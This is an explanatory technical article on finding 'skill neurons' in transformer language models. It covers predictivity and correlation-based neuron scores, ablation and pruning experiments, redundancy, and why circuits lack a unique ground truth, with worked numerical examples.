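# Finding skill neurons in language models and testing neuron scores when the true mechanism is unknown

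## What a skill neuron is, and why its true role is unknown

A skill neuron is a single unit inside a language model whose activity tracks a particular ability of the model, such as judging sentiment or multiplying numbers. Wang, Wen and colleagues introduced the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). They studied RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and found a neuron whose output tends to be much higher for favourable sentences from film reviews than for unfavourable ones. Checking whether the best neuron's output is above or below its average classifies 91.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 91.8% for the whole model after it has been adapted to the task.

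We cannot tell from the numbers whether RoBERTa uses this neuron to judge film reviews. The neuron might drive the verdict, or its activation might correlate with the verdict without affecting it.

An older case shows how much these two readings can differ. Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a "sentiment unit" in a recurrent network, a type of model that predates the transformer. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together, and they inferred that it held nearly all the information the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, then removed the unit from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy hardly fell and may even have risen in some cases, and a classifier with 100 random units did better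 than one with the sentiment unit. The two results are compatible because the signal was also present in other units. Neither shows whether the network itself used the sentiment unit to predict text.

### Neurons and their activations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token's position. Each of its layers updates these lists in two steps. An attention module moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer then works on every position separately. Skill neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. For a hidden state x, Wang and colleagues write it as

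FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

or, without the constants b₁ and b₂ and the transpose sign, f(xK)V. K and V are matrices of learned weights with one row per neuron, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. For neuron i, the layer takes the dot product of x with the row Kᵢ, adds a constant and applies f. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The layer then adds aᵢVᵢ to its output. So Kᵢ fixes what the neuron responds to, Vᵢ fixes what it contributes, and the activation fixes how much. The neuron is the pair of weight vectors, which stay the same once training ends; the activation is a number that changes with every position of every input.

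Models of the LLaMA type use a gated version:

FFN(h) = W⁽³⁾((W⁽¹⁾h) ⊙ SiLU(W⁽²⁾h)), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines neuron i as row i of W⁽¹⁾, row i of W⁽²⁾ and column i of W⁽³⁾. Its activation is entry i of W⁽¹⁾h multiplied by the SiLU of entry i of W⁽²⁾h. If either factor is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing. The first factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of its output vector.

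The word "neuron" has other meanings in this literature. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, use it for each of the 768 numbers in a layer's hidden state. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) also counts units inside the attention module, and some authors mean a single row of a weight matrix. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, they needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted feed-forward activations instead of the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. They hypothesize that the network has a reason to align its features with single neurons because f is applied to each activation individually, which is not true of the output coordinates. A finding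 about hidden-state dimensions therefore may not hold for feed-forward neurons.

### Soft prompts

A film review has many tokens, and a neuron has a different activation at each. Earlier work took the average or maximum of these activations. Both skill-neuron studies avoid this choice by using a soft prompt, which is a few extra input vectors that are the same size as ordinary token vectors but don't correspond to any word.

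The vectors start out random. For each training example, the model processes the text together with the soft prompt, the training procedure measures how improbable the model makes the right answer, and it then adjusts the vectors slightly so that the answer becomes more probable. Every weight of the model stays frozen. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, with x the instruction, y the desired completion and p₁ … pₗ the soft prompt, the quantity to minimise is

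−E[(1/|y|) Σⱼ log Pr(yⱼ | x, p₁, …, pₗ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)]

which is the average surprise per token of the right completion. They train 20 vectors and place them after the instruction, because in a model that reads from left to right a position has access only to what precedes it. The researchers then read every neuron's activation at the soft-prompt positions.

The model's weights stay fixed while the prompt is trained, so the neurons are the ones that pre-training produced. But their activations also depend on the prompt, which was trained to draw out the task, and a neuron may behave differently on ordinary text.

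### Five claims about a neuron

An attribution score is any number that ranks neurons by their supposed importance for a behaviour. One example is predictivity, the accuracy of a single neuron's activation as a yes-or-no classifier. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses another, |a · ∂log p/∂a|, which is the absolute value of the activation times the gradient of the predicted word's log-probability. This estimates, to first order, how much that log-probability would change if the activation went to zero. Ablation means actually replacing the activation with zero, an average or some other value, and running the model again. A circuit is the set of model parts, and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. Ground truth is independent knowledge of which parts those are, and ideally one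 would have it before trusting a score.

Papers on skill neurons tend to slide between five claims:

- The neuron predicts the skill, in that its activation goes with the label.
- The model uses the neuron, in that later computation draws on the activation when it produces the behaviour.
- The neuron, or the set, is necessary: removing it harms the skill.
- The set is sufficient: it is enough to produce the effect.
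- The set is unique: no other set would do.

Prediction is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest. Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and leave causality to future work.

Harm to a skill after a neuron is removed does not show that the neuron carries that skill, so necessity is weaker evidence than it may look. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 selected neurons of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to zero while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. This shrank the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Yavuz then gave the same 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, and the lead barely moved. Their activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on these neurons, but the experiment found no sign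 that they held information about particular capitals.

A model can also use a neuron that fails the necessity test. Earlier work on GPT-2 found backup components that stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main ones, and then take over their function. In such a model, ablating a main component reduces performance only a little, even though the model was using it.

Whether a group of neurons is sufficient always depends on what is being tested. Shilov and colleagues call a group sufficient when removing nearly all other feed-forward neurons in the same layers leaves the prediction unchanged, while attention and the remaining layers keep running. Yavuz instead asks whether overwriting a few neurons is enough to change an answer. Neither result means that the neurons could perform the task alone.

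### Two copies of one signal

A toy network shows how the claims come apart. Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Neurons A and B both have activation s, and the later layers add the two:

z = w_A·a_A + w_B·a_B, with w_A = w_B = 1

The network answers "positive" if z is above zero and "negative" if it is below. With both neurons intact, z = 2s. Removing either A or B leaves z = s, so every answer stays the same. Removing both leaves z = 0, which carries no information about the label. Each neuron predicts the label perfectly, and the network uses both, but either is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary or unique.

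If we set w_B to zero, B still predicts the label perfectly but contributes nothing to the output. The activations don't change, so a score that uses only activations and labels must rank A and B equally in both networks, even though only A contributes in the second.

Gradients do distinguish them here, because the gradient of z with respect to B's activation is w_B. But gradients would fail in the first network if its later layers capped the evidence at 1 in either direction. The cap would reduce the intact value 2s to s, and a small change in either activation would not alter the capped value, so the gradient would be zero for both neurons. A gradient score would then give A and B the same score as idle units, although together they decide every answer.

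Whether an answer key for this network should list A, B or the pair depends on which of the five claims the key is about, so even someone who knows every weight cannot say until that claim is chosen.

Real models contain arrangements of this kind. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after the article "an". On 100 prompts, they switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and tried all 64 subsets of the six. They measured the shift in the model's next-word probabilities as a KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.06 with all six neurons on and 4.56 with all six off. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Even without the strongest neuron, two of the others were enough to hold the shift at about 0.2. A group that copies names from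 earlier in the text was less redundant, and removing one of its neurons raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Why natural models come without an answer key

The toy network has two neurons, while Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each layer, and nobody designed what they do. Fan and colleagues call ground-truth labels for neurons impractical. A single neuron often captures several concepts, so a label such as "sentiment neuron" may describe only a fraction of what it does. Knowledge of one concept is also distributed over many neurons, and different sets of neurons can learn the same concept, so there is no single correct list of neurons for it.

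Some skills seem to be spread across more neurons than others. Arora and colleagues could control subject–verb agreement with roughly a hundred neurons. Shilov and colleagues, searching without a fixed list of skills, found a group of at most 128 neurons that accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of fresh prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. This is evidence of concentration, but it leaves about 90% of the prompts unexplained.

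Testing every possible group of neurons is impractical in a large model. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that finding groups by ablation means trying all possible combinations, an NP-hard problem (one for which no efficient general method is known). Yavuz could test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, but one layer of Llama has 2¹⁴³³⁶ subsets, far too many to test.

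Even the exhaustive search often found more than one set of neurons that could change a model's answer. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These alternatives appeared mostly where the model was unsure to begin with, though this pattern is exploratory and based on 28 cases.

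Larger structures behave similarly. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that pick out the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from the previous one, and obtained two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union, yet each did the task perfectly with everything else switched off. Removing either one cut accuracy to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two nearly separate circuits therefore passed the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. The model may not use both, since removing a thousand connections could disrupt the task for other reasons, and a search can assemble a working subnetwork that the intact model never relies on. Either way, passing both tests does not identify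 a single mechanism.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found several valid circuits for one behaviour in small networks, and several valid interpretations of one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that this ambiguity persists in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues say they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. They train and test their own method on models whose builders planted the mechanism and so know the circuit.

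## Scoring neurons by how well they predict task labels

The original way of finding skill neurons requires labelled examples but no knowledge of the network. If a neuron takes part in classifying film reviews, its activation should differ between favourable and unfavourable ones, and one can measure how well the activation predicts the label. Wang and colleagues built their 2022 method on this idea. They also considered perturbing each neuron in turn and observing how the predictions changed, but judged that this would take too much computation for the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in RoBERTa-base.

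### The predictivity score

For a task with two labels, 1 and 0, the method has six steps:

1. Train a soft prompt on the task while the model's weights stay frozen. Wang and colleagues used 127 vectors and put them before the text. RoBERTa reads in both directions, so a prompt at the front still has access to the whole sentence.
2. For each neuron N and prompt vector pᵢ, average the activation of N at pᵢ over the training examples. This average is the baseline.
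3. On separate validation examples, treat an activation above the baseline as a prediction of label 1 and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. Acc(N, pᵢ) is the share of correct predictions.
4. Take Pred(N, pᵢ) = max(Acc(N, pᵢ), 1 − Acc(N, pᵢ)). A neuron that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time.
5. Keep the prompt vector with the highest value.
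6. Repeat everything with five separately trained prompts and average the results.

In one line, with pₖⱼ for vector j of the k-th prompt:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ maxⱼ Pred(N, pₖⱼ)

The neurons with the highest values are the skill neurons. There is no fixed cut-off, and the number taken from the top of the ranking depends on the experiment.

Suppose a neuron's baseline is 0.4 at the first prompt vector and 0.9 at the second. These are invented activations for eight validation sentences:

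| | Sentence | Label | At p₁ | At p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warm and funny film. | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | The cast is superb. | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | I laughed all the way through. | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Not bad at all. | 1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Dull from start to finish. | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | A waste of two hours. | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | The plot makes no sense. | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | Great actors, terrible script. | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

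At p₁, the activations for sentences 1, 2, 3 and 8 exceed 0.4. The predictions are wrong for sentences 4 and 8 and right for the other six, so the accuracy is 0.75. At p₂, only the prediction for sentence 4 is right, so the accuracy is 0.125, which step 4 turns into 0.875. Step 5 keeps this value because it is higher than 0.75. If the other four training runs give 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 0.75, the neuron's predictivity is 0.85.

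Using the mean as the threshold makes the accuracy sensitive to outliers. If a few training reviews produced very large activations at p₁ and raised the baseline to 0.8, only sentence 1 would exceed it, and the accuracy would drop to 0.625 even though the eight activations were the same.

Step 4 also comes before the averaging, so a neuron can have a high predictivity even if it responds in opposite directions in different runs. For example, its activation might be high for favourable reviews in one run and high for unfavourable ones in the next, and both runs would count fully toward its score.

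Taking the best of 127 vectors and then the best of 36,864 neurons also selects for luck. This hardly matters for SST-2, the film-review task, because its validation set has 13,470 sentences. With balanced labels, a useless neuron's accuracy would typically differ from 50% by only about 0.4 percentage points, and even the luckiest of several million neuron–vector pairs should reach only about 52%. With only 100 sentences, the same selection could produce high scores from noise alone.

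### More than two labels

A single threshold divides examples into only two groups, so for tasks with three labels, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on two yes-or-no questions. In MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the first question separates "follows" from "contradicts" and the second separates "neither" from the rest. They kept the soft prompts of the full task and took equal numbers of neurons from the two rankings, so the top 100 neurons for MNLI include 50 from each. To measure accuracy on the full task, they trained a small logistic regression classifier on the activations of the two best neurons.

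The experiments used only two of the four topics in the news dataset AG News (business and sports) and two of the 14 in the encyclopedia dataset DBpedia (companies and athletes), so they did not test the scores on tasks with many labels.

### What the top neurons achieved

Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks. The first three columns of results give the accuracy of the top neuron (the top two for three-label tasks) in an untrained network, RoBERTa with a random prompt, and RoBERTa with a trained prompt. The last column gives the accuracy of the whole model with a trained prompt.

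| Task | Untrained network | Random prompt | Trained prompt | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 52.8% | 78.1% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Tweet (sentiment, 3 labels) | 48.3% | 48.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| MNLI (inference, 3 labels) | 32.2% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 54.3% | 69.5% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
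| AG News (2 topics) | 62.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| DBpedia (2 topics) | 60.9% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

On all five two-label tasks, one neuron comes within half a point of the whole model.

Tweet is the exception. Its two neurons reach 56.0%, against 70.0% for the whole model, and with a random prompt they do no better than neurons in an untrained network. The untrained network scored 48.3% in all five trials, so this is probably the share of the most common label. If so, the two neurons achieve only about a third of the whole model's improvement over always guessing that label.

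The random-prompt column is Wang and colleagues' main evidence that pre-training produces skill neurons and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to find. The evidence is convincing for the topic tasks, where training the prompt adds at most three points, but weak for MNLI, where the neurons reach 39.8% without a trained prompt and 74.7% with one. Untrained prompts written by people gave results similar to those from random prompts.

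They also asked whether a skill neuron is just a word detector. For the top SST-2 neuron, they listed the words whose input vectors are most and least similar to the neuron's weights, and the words on which it is most and least active, and concluded that none of them convey sentiment. The lists don't fully support this, because the least similar words include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", and the words with the lowest activation include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". A neuron that is more active on favourable reviews and less active on such words could get part of its score from detecting those words. In a cleaner second check, they trained prompts to answer with random words in place of "Positive" and "Negative", and the neuron rankings remained similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical order).

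### Noise, related tasks and pruning

These accuracies concern only the first of the five claims, prediction. To test whether the model needs the neurons, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations of more and more neurons. Accuracy on Tweet fell much faster when they started from the top of the ranking than when they chose neurons at random, and the same happened on the other six tasks. This is evidence for necessity, and indirectly for use. Because the noise was added to large groups of neurons, the result does not show that the single neuron with 91.6% accuracy matters.

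The choice of score mattered. When neurons were ranked by an older "selectivity index", noise in the top neurons did no more harm than noise in random ones.

Neuron rankings were also more strongly correlated between two sentiment tasks, or two topic tasks, than between tasks of different types, and they became more task-specific in higher layers. Adding noise to the top SST-2 or IMDB neurons hurt performance on Tweet more than adding noise to neurons chosen for other types of task. The neurons are therefore at least partly specific to a type of task, but these results don't show whether they serve sentiment in general or a particular dataset.

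The noise tests so far used the same trained prompts as the search for the neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted RoBERTa in two other ways that leave the neurons' weight vectors unchanged: adapter tuning, which inserts small trainable modules, and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. Noise in the neurons found with prompts still reduced accuracy more than noise in random neurons, so the importance of the selected neurons is not an artefact of the soft prompt.

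The pruning experiment comes closest to testing whether the top-scoring neurons are sufficient for a task. In the top nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers, the researchers kept the top-scoring 2% of neurons for a task and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector for every input, so they could add that vector to the layer's bias and delete the neuron. This left 66.6% of the model's parameters and made the model about 1.4 times as fast on a single processor. After prompt tuning, the pruned model scored 89.3% on SST-2 (91.8% before pruning), 70.0% on MNLI (76.8%) and 69.0% on Tweet (70.0%).

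The Tweet result suggests that the skill was spread over more than two neurons but only a small fraction of the total. However, pruning left attention and the bottom three layers intact, and the prompts were trained on the pruned model, so they could adapt to whatever remained. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with a random 2% of neurons, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed.

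None of these experiments tests uniqueness. All of them use one English-language model and classification tasks.

### A replication with misleading inputs

A year later, in the first substantial follow-up, *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the procedure on RoBERTa-base and T5-base. They could only score neurons in T5's encoder, the part that reads the input, and not in its decoder, which writes the output. They used five trained prompts of 100 vectors for each of eight two-label datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and ethical judgement. One of the five came from earlier work by other researchers, and they trained the other four themselves.

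Both models had a few highly predictive neurons per dataset, mostly in the upper layers, and tasks of the same type again produced similar rankings. Activations are much larger in T5 than in RoBERTa, so the same noise would affect the two models differently. Ackermann and Ohmer therefore set the top 1–15% of neurons to zero instead of adding noise, and accuracy fell more than when they zeroed random neurons. Random neurons are a weak baseline in T5, because many of its neurons are inactive on any given input and zeroing those changes nothing.

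If predictive neurons cluster in upper layers, as they found, depth might explain some of the gap between top-ranked and random neurons in the 2022 noise experiment, where the random neurons came from every layer. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, in the same numbers, would show whether it does. Ackermann and Ohmer ran their own analyses layer by layer, which reduces the problem.

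The new experiments used adversarial data, meaning examples altered slightly, with typos, synonyms or distracting text, so that models misclassify them. RoBERTa's accuracy fell below 50% on all three adversarial datasets. T5 scored 59.2% on paraphrases, 60.1% on inference and 45.4% on sentiment. Its paraphrase score is about what it would get by always guessing the most common label, because 59% of those examples have that label.

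In T5, the neuron rankings on normal and adversarial versions of a task were similar, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In RoBERTa they were unrelated (−0.01 to 0.07). Zeroing T5's usual skill neurons also hurt its performance on the adversarial paraphrase and inference data more than zeroing random ones did, but this was not true of RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps relying on the same skill neurons. However, they compared only two models, and the adversarial data came from attacks designed against BERT and RoBERTa, not T5. That design alone may explain both RoBERTa's lower accuracy and the change in its rankings.

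On the adversarial datasets, almost every neuron predicted the labels better than the model did. Taking the best of 100 prompt vectors may explain part of this, but Ackermann and Ohmer also conclude that the model may not rely on some highly predictive neurons.

Later work on larger models gives stronger evidence for that point. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) built activation-based classifiers, based on Wang and colleagues' method, for four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In all four models, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own highest-probability answers on all six tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.0%, which is chance, at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, while a classifier on its activations scored 86.0%. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not visibly use in its answers.

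### What later work kept and changed

Recent studies still score one neuron at a time, usually in both directions, but most have dropped the threshold. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a correlation, which also works for labels that are not yes-or-no.

Others use the AUROC, which is the probability that a neuron's activation is higher for a randomly chosen positive example than for a randomly chosen negative one. In the worked example, the activation at p₁ is higher for the favourable sentence in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81, and moving the baseline doesn't change it. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, scored neurons by max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC) to find those that predict when a model will give a false answer to a medical question. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision, which is high when positive examples come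 first in a list ordered from highest to lowest activation. A neuron that is less active on positive examples, like the one at p₂, would get a low score.

Later studies have also largely dropped the soft prompt, though Zhao and colleagues still train one. Wang and colleagues had found hardly any highly predictive neurons using the average or maximum activation over ordinary input tokens, but they left open whether prompt tuning was necessary. Vankadaru and colleagues read activations at the last token of the question, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* does so at the last token of the sentence. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token has access to the entire text. Reading activations there avoids the training runs and leaves the activations as they are in normal operation, but it gives up the averaging over five prompts.

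There are better safeguards against neurons that score well by chance. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, repeats the scoring with randomly sampled tokens in place of each real concept and records each neuron's best score. This measures how much a neuron can gain from having many chances. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares two ways of selecting neurons that separate human from machine text. One keeps every neuron with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passes a strict significance test. The other fits a single classifier to all neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The two methods select largely different neurons, and for text from GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA the joint method needs 4 to 13 times fewer. This is probably because scoring neurons separately keeps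 every copy of the same signal, whereas a second copy adds nothing to a joint classifier.

Some researchers score a neuron by its contribution to the output instead of by how well it predicts labels. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* estimates how much each possible answer's probability changes with the neuron's activation. Each neuron gets a separate value for every answer, so the task doesn't have to be split into yes-or-no questions. In three of the four models, this method improved accuracy on two knowledge tasks by 0.4 to 2.6 points, but it did much worse than activations on news topics. The selected neurons also stopped working well when the answer words changed, a weakness that the 2022 method did not show.

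Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also use gradients and look for "good" neurons that raise the probability of the right answer and "bad" ones that lower it. These categories differ from the two directions in the 2022 score, because a neuron whose activation is low for favourable reviews has a negative relation to the label but may well help the model answer correctly. Li and colleagues also present each multiple-choice question three times with the options shuffled, so that a lucky guess does not give a neuron a high score.

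*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels for individual examples, only a collection of texts from one domain, such as mathematics or code. It calculates how far each neuron's contribution points in the same direction as its layer's total output, then ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of the average, which is lower when the contribution varies a lot between inputs. Many neurons contribute steadily whatever the text, so the method can also exclude neurons that rank highly on a reference domain. A high score shows that a neuron helps determine what its layer adds to the hidden state, but later layers may not use that addition.

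## Scoring neurons by correlation with auxiliary metrics

Predictivity requires yes-or-no labels, which many abilities lack. A model may combine several skills to answer an open question, and may do so more or less well. Zhao and colleagues therefore score neurons by their correlation with an auxiliary metric, which can be any number computed for each example. The metric might be 1 for questions about spatial reasoning and 0 for all others, or it might be the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Using the loss doesn't require labeling the examples by skill.

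### From activations to a ranking

The method has six steps:

1. Train a soft prompt of 20 vectors, placed between the instruction and the answer.
2. Compute the metric for every example in a separate validation set.
3. Record each neuron's activation at each of the 20 prompt positions, and calculate the Pearson correlation between these activations and the metric.
4. Give each neuron the highest of its 20 correlations.
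5. Rank the neurons by the absolute value of that number and keep the top K, where the researcher chooses K.
6. Read the validation examples on which a selected neuron is most and least active, and look for something they have in common.

For one neuron at one prompt position, the correlation is

r = Σₙ (aₙ − ā)(mₙ − m̄) / √[Σₙ (aₙ − ā)² · Σₙ (mₙ − m̄)²]

Here aₙ and mₙ are the activation and the metric for example n, and ā and m̄ are their averages over all examples. The correlation is 1 if activation and metric rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

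We can calculate a correlation by hand from the eight invented film reviews in the predictivity example, with the label as the metric and the activations taken at the first prompt vector. The average activation is 0.45 and the average label is 0.5.

| Sentence | m | a | m − m̄ | a − ā | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
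| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.025 |

The products sum to 0.6. The squared deviations sum to 0.52 for the activations and 2 for the labels, so r = 0.6/√(0.52 × 2) ≈ 0.59. If the metric were a loss, the m column would contain numbers such as 0.3 or 1.7, and the calculation would be the same.

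Reading activations at the soft prompt, rather than taking their average or maximum over the words, matters more here than in simple classification. For example, "Time is a thief" is a metaphor, but none of its words is a metaphor on its own. Averaging would weaken the signal in a long question, and taking the maximum would make the score depend on a single word.

However, the prompt comes before the answer, so nothing in the answer can affect the activations at the prompt. A correlation found there concerns how the model has processed the prompt and can't show what happens while the model writes the answer.

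### The signed maximum and the comparison with predictivity

Step 4 is flawed as Zhao and colleagues write it, because taking the maximum before the absolute value can hide a strong negative correlation. In the film-review example, the correlation at the second prompt vector is r = −0.75, but the neuron's score would still be 0.59. A neuron with a correlation of −0.9 at 19 positions and 0.05 at the last would score 0.05 and drop out of the ranking.

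The ranking also depends on which class is labelled 1. If unfavourable reviews were labelled 1, every correlation would change sign and the example neuron would score 0.75. Taking the largest absolute value over the positions would fix both problems. The formula may only be a notation error, and the code may already do this.

Zhao and colleagues' method generalises the idea of the 2022 one but not its score. They call it a strict generalisation because, with a metric of 0 for one class and 1 for the other, it selects neurons that predict the class. However, it can rank those neurons differently. Suppose neuron A has activations of 1, 1, 1 and 9 on four favourable reviews and −1, −1, −1 and −9 on four unfavourable ones. Neuron B has 1, 1, 1 and −1 on the favourable reviews and −1 on all the unfavourable ones. With the threshold at the average activation, A classifies every review correctly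 and B gets one wrong, so A ranks first by accuracy. But B ranks first by correlation, with 0.77 to A's 0.65, because A's activations vary so much within each class.

The two scores agree when activations take only two values and both the values and the labels split the examples evenly. In that case, r = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Some evidence suggests that correlation is a better score than accuracy, at least for rare skills. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of measuring how well a concept's labels match a neuron's activations. It took neurons with a known or best-matching concept and corrupted the labels, either by deleting about half of the positive ones at random or by adding about as many false ones. A sensible score should drop in both cases. On real neurons, Pearson correlation dropped more than 99% of the time in both tests, whereas accuracy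 dropped 24% of the time when labels were missing and 70% of the time when there were extra ones. If a concept is rare, most examples have neither the concept nor a high activation, and these examples largely determine the accuracy, whatever happens to the others.

Correlation also ranked first when Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure identified the right concept for neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's output layer. AUROC, which several later skill-neuron studies use, performed poorly when there were extra labels.

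These results matter less for the film-review tasks, where the two labels are about equally common. In simulations with concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly all the measures passed the extra-labels test. Predictivity also uses a different cut-off from the accuracy measure, so the percentages don't apply directly to it.

### Skills marked by labels

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model. In the first experiment, they asked GPT-4 to write questions and answers that required either spatial reasoning or a metaphor. The metric recorded whether the requested skill was spatial reasoning. The highest-ranked neuron had clearly different activation distributions for the two skills, and the top ten neurons all had correlations of at least 0.83.

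So the model has neurons that distinguish the two kinds of question. It is less clear whether these neurons have anything to do with spatial reasoning, because the questions probably also differ in vocabulary. A spatial question is likely to contain "where", "left" or "on the table", and a neuron that detects such words would score well. A high-scoring neuron might equally be one that activates only on metaphors. One could test these alternatives with metaphors that use spatial words ("she is on the right side of history") and with questions on other subjects that use neither skill.

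The metric also ignores whether the answer is right. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a ball is to the right of a box, the box is on a table, and the answer is that the ball is to the right of the table. This doesn't follow, since the ball could be on the table too. The pair still counts as spatial reasoning because that is what GPT-4 had to produce.

The second experiment used HANS, which, like MNLI, tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to catch models that rely on three shortcuts:

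- Lexical overlap: if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, assume that it follows.
- Subsequence: if the second sentence appears word for word as a stretch of the first, assume that it follows.
- Constituent: if that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, assume that it follows.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) gives a simple case where the first shortcut fails: "the lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "the actor saw the lawyer". Training on MNLI favors such shortcuts because few of its examples contradict them. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 that do in a training set of about 393,000.

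HANS has 30,000 examples, 10,000 for each shortcut, according to *Generalization in NLI* (2021). They come from 30 sentence templates, and each shortcut leads to the right answer in half of its templates and the wrong answer in the other half. The type of shortcut is therefore unrelated to the right answer, so a neuron can't score well merely by tracking whether the second sentence follows from the first.

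Zhao and colleagues set the metric to 1 for examples in the lexical-overlap group and 0 for the other two groups. The top neuron's activations again differed clearly, this time between all three groups, and the tenth-best neuron had a correlation of 0.43. They conclude that the method can isolate neurons for fine-grained linguistic skills.

A correlation of 0.43 is moderate. If a third of the validation examples are in the lexical-overlap group, as in HANS as a whole, the average activations of that group and the rest are about one standard deviation apart, so the two groups' activations still overlap considerably.

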